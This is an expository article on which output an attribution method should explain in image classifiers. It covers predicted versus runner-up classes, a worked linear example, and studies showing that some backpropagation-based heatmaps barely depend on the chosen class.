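# Choosing what an attribution method explains: runner-up classes, score differences and other functions of a network's outputs

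## What an attribution method explains

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Each part receives a number, called its attribution, for how much it raised or lowered the output. For images, software usually shows these numbers as a coloured overlay on the picture, called a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) describes the common colouring as red for features that raise the output and blue for features that suppress it.

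A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, produces a number for each class, but an attribution divides up a single number, so the user has to choose which one. The chosen number is the target quantity, which some authors call the quantity of interest. Most users choose the score of the class that the network predicted, but the mathematics of the methods doesn't require this.

### From many scores to one number

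Take a network that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object. For each image its last layer gives a thousand raw scores, the logits, one per class. Write z_k for the logit of class k. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) uses P for the predicted class, which is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so P also has the largest logit.

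Formal definitions of attribution tend to assume that one of the network's outputs has already been chosen. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) represent the network as a function F that takes n input values and returns a single number between 0 and 1, so the notation leaves out the other classes. An attribution is then a list of n contributions to F(x), measured relative to a baseline, which is a reference input that stands for the absence of any evidence (for object recognition they suggest a black image). Ancona and colleagues include all the outputs in their notation. Their network returns a vector, the user chooses a "target neuron" c, and the resulting attributions carry c as a superscript. One image therefore has as many attribution maps as the network has outputs.

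In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16, an image network trained on a thousand classes, labelled a photograph of an octopus "eel" with a probability of 70 per cent. The chapter's heatmaps for that photograph all target the highest-scoring class, so they are maps of the eel score. They don't directly explain the network's score for any other class, though the same code could have produced maps for those scores too.

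*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) is unusually explicit about the choice. In its framework, the user supplies a quantity of interest along with the inputs to study and the layer to examine. For example, the user can choose the cat score to explain why the network classified an image as a cat, or the cat score minus the dog score to explain how the network tells cats from dogs. In the TruLens software, the quantity of interest is a function argument, as described in the documentation page *Attribution Methods*. The user can pass the index of a class, a pair of classes to compare, or any function of the outputs. The default for input attributions is "max", which selects the top-scoring class.

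In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) fix f(x) as the logit of a target class, then sort attribution methods by five other choices, such as the baseline and the way of removing a feature. The first item on their reporting checklist is to state whether the explained quantity is a logit, a probability, a loss or something else. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both divided up the same number, and only then comparing baselines or sampling error.

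### A worked example

A small example shows most of the effects of the choice of target. Suppose a photograph shows a syringe, and a classifier has three classes: screwdriver, syringe and spoon. Its inputs are three parts of the image, a long shaft, a grip and a barrel, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The classifier is linear, so each class's logit is the sum of that class's fixed weights for the parts present. The baseline is an image with none of the parts, for which all three logits are zero.

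| Class | Shaft | Grip | Barrel | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver (predicted) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.615 |
| Syringe (true label) | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.373 |
| Spoon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.011 |

The classifier narrowly misclassifies this image. Syringe is the runner-up class, meaning that the model gave it substantial probability but did not predict it. Each row of the table is a complete attribution for one logit, and the rows differ. An attribution for the screwdriver logit correctly shows that the barrel contributed nothing to that logit.

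Ancona and colleagues proved that several of the best-known methods, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and a standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation, return identical attributions when the model is linear. For the linear classifier above, they would all return the rows already shown, so any difference between two explanations of this image's logits comes only from the choice of target. On deep networks, the methods return different attributions because they treat nonlinearity differently.

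### How the methods divide the number

The oldest approach, and the one that needs the least computation, is to differentiate f with respect to the input. The resulting gradient contains one slope for each input value, such as how fast f would rise if a particular pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, using the same backpropagation procedure as training. Users often plot the absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for the target and evidence against it.

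An input's contribution to f depends on its value as well as on the slope of f with respect to it. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model of future capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The slope for the second investment is almost ten times the slope for the first. But if 100,000 dollars go into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the total and the second for only 10,000. Gradient times input gets these dollar amounts by multiplying each slope by the value of its input. It still differentiates f at only one point, which can go badly wrong when f has levelled off.

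Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case of such levelling: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input assigns x nothing, although x is the sole reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, differentiates f at many points along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the results:

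IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

In the flat example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. This illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Completeness holds for any f the user supplies. In the syringe example, the attributions sum to 5 if the target is the screwdriver logit and to 4.5 if it is the syringe logit, and neither sum is a better account of "the prediction" than the other. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

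*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method of the same name for convolutional image networks. These networks process an image into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids in which each cell records how strongly a learned pattern appears at that location. Grad-CAM differentiates the chosen class's logit with respect to the last stack of maps rather than the pixels, averages the slopes over each map to get one weight per map, and adds the maps together using those weights. It then sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and stretches the grid, which is 14 by 14 cells in VGG, over the photograph. The result shows regions rather than individual pixels and does not satisfy completeness at the pixel level. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the class score could be replaced by "any differentiable activation", including a word in a caption.

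Layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output among the inputs instead of computing slopes. The user assigns the target neuron a "relevance" equal to its output and assigns every other output neuron zero. The algorithm then works backwards layer by layer, splitting each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. In the idealised form that Sarpong and Commey present, the total relevance is the same in every layer, so the pixels' relevances sum to the target neuron's output.

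LIME hides random subsets of the input's parts, runs the network on each altered input, and records f. It then fits a linear model to these records, giving more weight to altered inputs closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. LIME doesn't use derivatives, so it works on models whose internals nobody can inspect. Its results depend on how one hides the parts, since a photograph with grey patches may look unlike anything in the network's training data.

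Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are parts of the input. A part's Shapley value is the average change in f when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts one by one to an empty input. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The variable added second gets credit for the whole output, so each variable averages one half over the two orders. Removing each variable separately from the full input would credit each with 1, for a total of twice the actual output. The exact calculation evaluates the model on every subset of parts, which becomes infeasible beyond about twenty parts, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP use sampling.

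There is no settled answer to which of these methods gives the right division, and *Saliency Maps* identifies the lack of any ground truth to check explanations against as a major reason. The choice of target is easier to analyze. At least for the gradient, we can write down exactly how the explanation changes when the target does.

### Choosing a target means choosing weights

Let h be any function of the logits: a single logit, a difference of two, a probability, a loss. The input affects h only by way of the logits, so the chain rule of calculus gives

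∇ₓh = Σ_k (∂h/∂z_k) × ∇ₓz_k

where ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. The last factor is the gradient explanation of class k's own score. The factor before it is a plain number that says how strongly h responds to that score. Every plain gradient explanation is therefore a weighted sum of the explanations of the individual class scores, and someone who chooses a target is choosing the weights.

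In software, these weights are the signal that starts the backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues set the signal to 1 for the desired class and 0 for all the others, which are the weights for the target h = z_c. Starting the same backward pass with different weights explains a different target and takes the same amount of computation.

In the syringe example, if the target gives the screwdriver, syringe and spoon logits the weights a, b and c, the shaft's attribution is 3a + 3b + c, the grip's is 2a and the barrel's is 1.5b. The barrel therefore has a nonzero attribution only when b is nonzero. No refinement of the attribution method will make the barrel appear in an explanation of the screwdriver logit, because the barrel did not contribute to that logit.

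For a target such as z_screwdriver − z_syringe, the weights are constants, with 1 for screwdriver, −1 for syringe and 0 for every other class. For a probability, the weights come from the derivative of the softmax and change from image to image. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) showed this for XGradCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The explanation of a class's probability equals the sum of all the classes' logit explanations, each multiplied by the derivative of that probability with respect to the corresponding logit.

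The identity also holds for other attribution methods, though for some only under certain conditions. It holds for gradient times input, which only multiplies both sides by the input. It holds for Integrated Gradients when the weights are constant, and Sundararajan and colleagues list this property, linearity, among their axioms. If the target is a probability, the weights change along the path from baseline to input, and for a deep network there may be no single set of weights that reproduces the result. Shapley values are also linear in the function they are computed for. The standard rules of relevance propagation are linear if each output neuron starts with its logit multiplied by its weight. LIME is linear if its fit has no complexity penalty, but it normally includes one to keep the stand-in model simple.

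Taking absolute values breaks the identity, and so does the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM, which Eriksson and colleagues left out of their versions. With the ReLU, subtracting one class's heatmap from another's gives a different result from running Grad-CAM on the difference of the two scores. Explaining a combination of scores with that method therefore requires combining the scores first.

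## Why the predicted class became the usual target

The habit of explaining the predicted class is older than most of the methods described above. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, built it into their definition of an explanation. Write g(x₀) for the class that a classifier assigns to the input x₀. Their explanation is the gradient, at that input, of the probability that the right class is some other one:

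ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g(x₀) | X = x), taken at x = x₀

A positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely. Since P(Y ≠ c) equals 1 − P(Y = c), its gradient is the gradient of the predicted class's probability with the sign reversed. The class is the one the classifier predicts, so the user doesn't have to choose it.

Starting from the label was practical because Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain any classifier, including support vector machines, whose raw output can't be read directly as a probability. For those classifiers, they fitted a stand-in model to imitate the labels and differentiated its probabilities. The stand-in estimated a probability for every class, so they could have used it to explain any class.

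For problems with two classes, the same paper instead explains the probability of the positive class, whatever the prediction. In one application, a model sorted 4,512 test compounds into mutagenic (able to cause mutations in DNA) and harmless. Baehrens and colleagues explained the probability of "mutagenic" for all of them, so they could average the gradients over the whole set and rank 142 molecular substructures by their effect. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, and five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138. If the target had followed the prediction, the gradients' signs would have flipped between the two groups of compounds, and the average would have been hard to interpret.

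### What the later papers computed and showed

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used gradients to make saliency maps for a large image network. Each map ranks pixels by their influence on the logit of a class the user chooses, which need not be the predicted class. It shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest across the three colour channels.

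The maps they printed are all for the top-scoring class, on randomly selected test images from the ImageNet recognition challenge. Their network's first choice was wrong on 39.7 per cent of the validation images, so some of the printed maps probably explain a wrong label. They also computed maps for other classes in their entry to the challenge's localisation contest, where they turned saliency maps into boxes around objects for each of the five highest-scoring classes.

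Simonyan and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities. They explain this choice in another part of the paper, where they generate an artificial image that maximises a class's score. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted the image to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried maximising the probability and found the results less striking. They give no separate reason for using logits in the saliency maps, and the argument doesn't automatically apply there, because sensitivity to the other classes' scores may be an advantage when the aim is to explain a choice among classes.

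Sundararajan and colleagues explained the highest-scoring class in their object-recognition examples and printed its label and softmax score beside each picture. In the best-known example, the network gave "fireboat" a score of 0.999961, according to a companion post, Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*. Gradient times input, summed over the image, accounts for only 0.000046 of this and highlights irrelevant pixels below a bridge. As the image brightens from black, the score climbs steeply at first but is nearly flat beyond about a fifth of full brightness, so the gradient at full brightness is small. Integrated Gradients includes the gradients from the darker versions, where the boat and its spout of water matter most.

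The fireboat is a good test of how a method handles levelling off. It is an easy case for the choice of target, because the other 999 classes have a combined probability of 0.000039 and there is no runner-up to explain. The post also covers harder cases, in which none of the network's top five labels was correct, but it shows maps only for the wrong top label. These maps picked out blurry shapes resembling a walking stick and a vacuum cleaner, a useful clue to what went wrong. The published function takes the label as an argument, so mapping the correct class would have taken one more call.

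Selvaraju and colleagues used this freedom more fully. In their opening figure, they explain both "tiger cat" and "boxer" for one photograph of a cat and a dog. They also explained a model that answers questions about pictures, mapping the answers "red", "yellow" and "yellow and red" to a question about the colour of a fire hydrant. Yet they describe a good visual explanation as one "justifying a predicted class", and the 2013 saliency method as taking derivatives of "predicted class scores", although its formula accepts any class.

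### Reasons for the convention

None of these papers argues at length for explaining the predicted class, but the ways people use and test the maps suggest several reasons. The most natural is that people act on the prediction. The fireboat post gives the example of a doctor who wants to check which pixels of a scan led to a positive diagnosis.

However, a network predicts a class because it scores higher than the others, and an attribution for that class's score alone leaves out the other scores. In the syringe example, the predicted class is screwdriver, and the shaft has the largest attribution for it, 3, compared with 2 for the grip. If we remove the shaft, the logits become 2 for screwdriver, 1.5 for syringe and 0 for spoon, and the prediction remains screwdriver. If we remove the grip instead, the logits become 3, 4.5 and 1, and the prediction changes to syringe, even though the grip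 contributed less than the shaft to the screwdriver score.

Sundararajan and colleagues draw a related distinction when they defend completeness. They call it clearly desirable when someone uses the score as a number, for example to estimate insurance premiums, and "not just to pick the top label". An insurer who sets premiums by the score wants to know what makes it up, while an explanation of the ranking is more useful to someone who only reads off the top label.

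A second reason is that new inputs come without labels. A hospital doesn't know the true diagnosis when it runs the model, so it can't routinely ask for an explanation of the true class. This is a good reason not to make the true class the default, but it doesn't rule out the runner-up, which anyone can find by sorting the scores.

A single map is also easier to read than several. Nobody will look at a thousand maps of one image, but a few are manageable. Simonyan and colleagues processed five classes per image for the localisation contest, and the original LIME paper displays explanations for three. Plain gradients need only one backward pass per class, so the extra computation is modest. With Integrated Gradients, five classes would take between 100 and 1,500 gradient evaluations.

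A second map was also less useful when the method produced nearly the same picture for every class. Selvaraju and colleagues report that guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, produces almost indistinguishable maps for the cat and the dog. Only some methods have this defect, and a user who explains only the predicted class cannot notice it.

### How evaluation reinforced it

Researchers who compare attribution methods need a score to measure, and they have mostly used the score of the predicted or labelled class. In a deletion test, they remove or scramble the highest-ranked parts of the input and record how far the score falls. A large fall is supposed to indicate a good attribution.

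The result of a deletion test depends on which score is measured. In the syringe example, removing the shaft lowers the screwdriver logit by 3 and removing the grip lowers it by 2, which supports ranking the shaft first. But the screwdriver probability falls from 0.615 to 0.574 without the shaft and to 0.178 without the grip, so by that measure the ranking is wrong. A deletion test on the logit therefore can't justify choosing the logit as the target, because using the logit as the measure already presupposes that choice.

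Localisation tests compare a heatmap with a hand-drawn box around an object, so they work only for classes that have a box. Selvaraju and colleagues followed the ImageNet rules and scored the boxes for the top one and top five predicted classes. They also used the pointing game, in which the experimenter makes a map for the true label and checks whether its hottest point lies on the object.

Localization tests can include classes other than the top prediction, as the extended pointing game in the Grad-CAM paper does. It uses maps for the top five predictions, and a map "rejects" its class if its maximum stays below a threshold. A rejection counts as a success when the object is absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent, against 60.30 for c-MWP, an earlier method that contrasts classes. But the test rewards maps for agreeing with the photograph. If the network found evidence for an absent object,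 a faithful map should show it, and would be marked wrong.

Sundararajan and colleagues had doubts about both kinds of test. A scrambled image may score lower only because it resembles nothing in the training data, and an object's surroundings can legitimately contribute to a prediction, as a leaf can when the network predicts a butterfly. These objections apply to any target, so they don't favour the predicted class either.

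### How software asks for a target

Current libraries let users explain any class, but their defaults differ. TruLens defaults to "max", including for Integrated Gradients, and its *Quantities of Interest* describes this as attributing towards "the maximum-predicted class". Calibrated Explanations, a library that attaches uncertainty ranges to its explanations, also explains the predicted class by default when there are more than two classes.

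Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, has no such fallback for a classifier with several outputs. The user must pass the index of an output, which is usually "the target class", according to Captum's reference page *Integrated Gradients*. In the forum thread *How to use Captum on a network with matrix output*, a user who left out the index reports that the software required one. How to set the target is the first entry in Captum's *FAQ*, so the question is probably common. In a usage guide also titled *Integrated Gradients*, Captum's developers explain a toy network's output for class 5 and call the choice of class arbitrary.

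Users of Xplique, a library from the research project DEEL, choose the class to explain with a list that has one entry per output. According to DEEL's documentation page *API*, they put a 1 at the class of interest and 0 everywhere else, or a −1 in place of the 1 to see what counts against the class. The page's example is a classifier for dogs, cats and fish, applied to a photograph of a fish. A user who wants to know why the model recognised a fish enters [0, 0, 1]. DEEL warns that "Sometimes the explanation might be non-sense" and gives as one possible reason that the model did not predict the requested output. If it predicted a cat, the user might prefer to enter [0, 1, 0] to see why.

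The warning is useful for someone who assumes that the model recognised the fish, since a map of the fish score does not explain the answer "cat", but it is too strong as a general rule. To the extent that the method describes any score correctly, it describes the fish score correctly, whether or not fish ranked first. In an extreme example, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰ and that of "tiger cat" to about 10⁻¹⁶, but the Grad-CAM maps for those two logits still highlighted the right animals. This is only one image, but it shows that an explanation of an unpredicted class can still make sense.

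Software defaults probably did not create the convention. TruLens cites the Integrated Gradients paper as the source of its method, and that paper already explained the top class. Captum's users have to name a class, but the customary choices are still mostly the same. In the documentation for Alibi, another explanation library, Seldon writes that a classifier's gradient usually refers to the true class or the predicted one. But a default like TruLens's keeps the convention going, because users can get a heatmap without learning that there was a choice.

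### When one class is enough

Some networks for two-class problems have a single sigmoid output F, the probability of the positive class. The negative class has probability 1 − F, and its attributions are those for F with the signs reversed, so one attribution map explains both classes. In the forum thread *Integrated gradients for negative labeled examples*, a user asks how to explain negative examples when Captum always explains the positive class. A reply recommends switching to a softmax, but the user can keep the sigmoid and reverse the signs.

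With only two classes, a map that explains the predicted class already compares it with the other class. When Baehrens and colleagues explained why a classifier labeled a handwritten digit a 2 and not an 8, the explanation included the strokes that would have completed the 8.

The predicted class is also a reasonable target when the network is very confident, as with the fireboat, but there are two qualifications. First, the probability tends to be flat when confidence is high, and plain gradients work worst where it is flat. Baehrens and colleagues note that their explanation vector is zero where the predicted class's probability peaks. Second, the image may contain other objects. The altered photograph confidently labelled "airliner" contained a dog and a cat, which a map of the airliner score would not be expected to show.

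Explaining only the predicted class leaves out the most when another class scores almost as high. The screwdriver map omits the barrel, which brought the syringe score within half a logit of the screwdriver score. Runner-up classes matter in practice because they often include the correct class when the prediction is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues report that VGG-16's first choice was wrong on 30.38 per cent of ImageNet validation images and that all of its top five were wrong on 10.89 per cent. The correct class was therefore among the next four in nearly two thirds of its mistakes, though these figures don't measure how close the scores were.

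People may also want help most in close cases. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that eye specialists could use attributions to decide the grade in borderline cases of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that their example network grades by severity. A specialist torn between two grades would need to see the evidence for both, but the map in their paper explains only the predicted grade.

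The default map is also unstable near a tie. Suppose the barrel adds 1.9 to the syringe logit instead of 1.5. Screwdriver is still the predicted class, with a probability of 0.52 against 0.47 for syringe, and the attributions for shaft, grip and barrel are 3, 2 and 0. If the barrel adds 2.1, the two probabilities are swapped, syringe becomes the predicted class, and the attributions change to 3, 0 and 2.1. A change of 0.2 in one logit has removed the grip from the explanation and added the barrel.

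## Explaining a runner-up class by its own score

The simplest way to explain a runner-up class is to keep the attribution method and make that class's logit the target. For the syringe photograph, the attributions for shaft, grip and barrel are (3, 2, 0) for the screwdriver logit and (3, 0, 1.5) for the syringe logit. The syringe attributions show that the barrel raised the score of the correct class. But the shaft ranks first for both classes, so software that highlighted only the top-ranked part would produce the same picture for each.

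### Why shared evidence dominates

Two classes can score highly on one image for unrelated reasons, as when a photograph contains both a cat and a dog. When the image contains only one object, two classes often score highly because they share visual features, which raise both logits.

An attribution for a single logit gives a part full credit for raising that logit, even if the part raised the other logits just as much. The shaft contributes 3 units to both the screwdriver logit, which totals 5, and the syringe logit, which totals 4.5, so it doesn't help the classifier choose between them. The grip and the barrel do, but each ranks second in the map for its own class.

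Heatmap software can make the maps look even more alike. If it rescales each map so that the strongest attribution gets the brightest colour, the shaft looks equally important for both classes, though it contributed 3 to the score for screwdriver and only 1 to the score for spoon. Plotting the maps on a common colour scale avoids this, as does printing each class's logit beside its map.

### Evidence against a class

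The Grad-CAM paper also proposes a way to show which image regions count against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the class score's gradient before averaging it into weights, then combine the feature maps and set negative values to zero as usual. This amounts to choosing −z_c as the target. The resulting map shows the regions where the original weighted sum is negative, which ordinary Grad-CAM leaves blank.

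Selvaraju and colleagues call the results counterfactual explanations and illustrate them with one photograph of a cat and a dog. They say that removing what the map highlights would make the model more confident in the class. This is reasonable when a region lowers that class's score without changing the others, but it can fail when the region affects several classes.

Suppose the syringe photograph also contains a dinner plate, which lowers the screwdriver logit by 1 and the syringe logit by 2. The logits are then 4 for screwdriver, 2.5 for syringe and 1 for spoon, and the screwdriver probability is 0.786. The negated screwdriver map highlights the plate. But removing the plate restores the original logits and lowers the screwdriver probability to 0.615, because the syringe logit rises more than the screwdriver logit.

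The negated map also misses evidence that helps a rival class without hurting the target class. In the original example, no part has a negative weight for screwdriver, so the negated screwdriver map is blank, even though the barrel brought syringe's score close to screwdriver's. A negated map also doesn't show which class a highlighted region supports, because it explains only one class's score.

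### Methods that ignore the target

Maps for two classes can look alike because the classes share evidence. In the linear example the attributions are exact, so the overlap between the screwdriver and syringe rows comes from the classifier itself. Otherwise, the maps may look alike because the attribution method produces much the same map whatever the target. A user can't tell which is the cause by looking at two similar heatmaps, but researchers have found ways to test for the second.

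Guided backpropagation is the best-known method with this problem. It computes a gradient but also sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network. This produces clean outlines of objects where the plain gradient produces speckle. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object, made a map for each kind, and asked 43 online workers which of the two each map showed. The workers were right 44.44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation, no better than guessing, and 61.23 per cent of the time when the maps were first multiplied by the Grad-CAM map for the same class.

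*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why the class has so little effect. It starts with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense layer that computes the logits. The weights are random with mean zero. The map for class k is a sum over the patches of the image. For each patch, it adds up the filters that responded, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to logit k.

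With the plain gradient, those connecting weights are as often negative as positive, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, whose average is the same for every class. With enough filters, the sum therefore no longer depends on the class. It reduces to the average of the filters that responded to each patch, which points in the same direction as the patch. The map is then approximately a copy of the input image, whichever logit the user chose.

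Training changes how the map looks, but the map still hardly depends on which class is being explained. Trained filters respond to patterns such as edges, so the map loses its smooth patches and looks more like a drawing of the object. Nie and colleagues argue that in a trained VGG-16, the signals that run back to the image from any two neurons in the first dense layer are nearly the same. Each class combines those neurons in different proportions, but the signals are so similar that this hardly changes the map.

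To check this, they took 10,000 ImageNet images, made maps for two randomly chosen logits of each image, and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both a trained and an untrained VGG-16. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

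The untrained network passes such a test even though its gradient maps are noise, because the maps differ strongly from class to class. A method has to respond to the choice of class to explain a runner-up, but that alone doesn't make its maps informative.

### A wider family with the same fault

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found the problem in many other methods that alter backpropagation, including some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. Relevance propagation has several rules for dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs. The z⁺ rule counts only the inputs that contributed positively, so passing relevance back through a layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries.

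Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A matrix of rank one has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors, and multiplying it by any vector v gives

Cv = (γᵀv) c

The result is always a multiple of c. The choice of class affects only v, the vector that starts the backward pass, so it can change the strength of the map but not its pattern. Rescaling the map for display removes the difference in strength. Geometrically, each multiplication by a non-negative matrix mixes the previous columns, so the new columns stay inside the cone spanned by the old ones. This cone narrows with every layer until it is nearly a line.

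Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the researchers measured how strong the convergence is in practice. For each of 200 validation images, they made one map for the true class and another for a class chosen at random, a comparison they called the random-logit test. They compared the two maps with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. Methods that suffer from the convergence scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, they used the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. After rescaling, the two maps differed by a total of 0.000371.

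A random class is a good choice here because it usually has little to do with the image, so shared evidence is unlikely to explain a similarity score near 1. The scores of 0.4 to 0.8 are harder to interpret, since the remaining similarity could come from the network or from the method.

DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. It propagates differences between the network's activations on the input and on a reference input, and it tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that discarding negative contributions is the cause. The simplest rule of relevance propagation keeps negative contributions and doesn't converge. In ordinary ReLU networks, it gives the same result as gradient times input. Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and Shapley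 values also avoid this fault, because they use the true gradient or only the network's outputs.

Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why few people had noticed the fault. First, there is no correct map to compare with, so a user who sees a strange map can blame the network. Second, most pictures in the standard image collections show one object, so a map that outlines the object looks right for the predicted class, and a user would have to explain another class to find the fault. Third, the fault may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local low-level features are enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain no conflicting evidence.

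Later work accepts the finding but disputes what it means. Sarpong and Commey still give guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such checks. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that these maps represent the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each input. If so, the maps could still help someone see what a network uses in an image, but would do little to distinguish screwdriver from syringe.

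### Several images in one grid

Attribution methods can also be tested on images built so that the location of the evidence for each class is known. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tile four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and explain each class in turn. The score, taken from an earlier test called the grid pointing game, is the share of positive attribution that falls in the quarter showing the class being explained. A map that ignored the class would average 0.25 over the four quarters, and a perfect one would score 1. They used only photographs the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, and computed 2,000 attributions per method.

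The gradient-based methods did badly at the pixel level, where positive attributions were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct quarter as inside it. But when the researchers applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the last convolutional layer, as users normally do with Grad-CAM, all three methods localised the classes about equally well. Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped. On the VGG network, Integrated Gradients with a wide blur scored higher than Grad-CAM. So the pixel-level maps did contain information about the class, but noise obscured it.

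This test can also mark a faithful map as wrong. In one grid, two quarters contained dogs of different breeds, and covering up one dog changed the score of the other's breed. A map that highlights both dogs is then correct, because both contribute to the score. To rule this out, Rao and colleagues rebuilt the network so that each quarter had its own classification head, unconnected to the other quarters. Any attribution outside the quarter being explained is then certainly an error. They also put the same class in two opposite corners and explained only one of them.

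Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on this stricter test, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM, however, highlighted both copies of the class, although only one could have affected the score. This is because it averages the gradient over all locations before weighting the feature maps, which removes the information about which copy mattered. LayerCAM, a related method that skips the averaging, did not have this problem.

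In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), the same researchers extended the tests to larger networks and added relevance propagation. One version of it localised classes better than every other method at every depth of the network. Although this version uses the z⁺ rule in most of its convolutional layers, it uses a rule that keeps negative contributions in the dense layers at the end, where the network combines features into class scores.

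Sixt and colleagues had examined similar mixtures of rules, and their analysis suggests how both results can be true. On VGG-16, they found that the dense layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map for a given class, but couldn't change which details stood out within a region. The map can therefore pick out the right quarter of a grid, but can't separate a screwdriver's grip from a syringe's barrel if both lie in the same small region. Rao and colleagues also found that the good result depended heavily on how much extra weight the rule gave to positive contributions.

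### Two classes for the same object

The predicted class and the runner-up are often competing labels for a single object, and a grid doesn't test that case. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) test it in *CASE*. For each image, they make one map for the top class and one for the second, take the highest-ranked 5 per cent of pixels in each, and measure how much the two sets overlap. A method passes if its median overlap is significantly below 50 per cent. They tried five Grad-CAM-type methods on four convolutional networks and two single-label photograph datasets, and most of the methods failed.

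Grad-CAM still succeeds on images of cats and dogs and on grids, probably because its coarse maps can separate two classes in different places much more easily than two possible labels for one object.

However, the test doesn't distinguish a bad method from evidence that the classes really share. Even exact attributions would fail it in the linear example, because if we keep only the highest-ranked part for each class, the shaft comes first for both and the overlap is 100 per cent. Williamson and colleagues also report failures for classes with little in common, which are harder to explain by shared evidence. Their own method lowers the overlap by removing the part of the gradient that the class shares with classes the network often confuses it with, but it then explains only what distinctively raised the score, not everything that raised it.

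Benchmarks from 2026 give more evidence about where maps point than about whether they change with the class. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the original pointing game, which checks only a map's hottest point, to several networks. With all the maps averaged to the same coarse grid, two forms of relevance propagation led on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and one form of relevance propagation led on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. But a method could do well on a photograph with one object even if it returned the same map for every class.

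*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 images, but it always explains the predicted class, so it can't show whether a method would give a different map for the runner-up. *DAVE* (2026) uses the grid pointing game on vision transformers, so at least that form of class test has been applied to newer networks.

### Rudin's husky and flute

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known objection to such heatmaps in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two essentially identical maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". She argues that if the same region is highlighted for both classes, a user learns which part of the image the network uses but not why it chose one label over the other.

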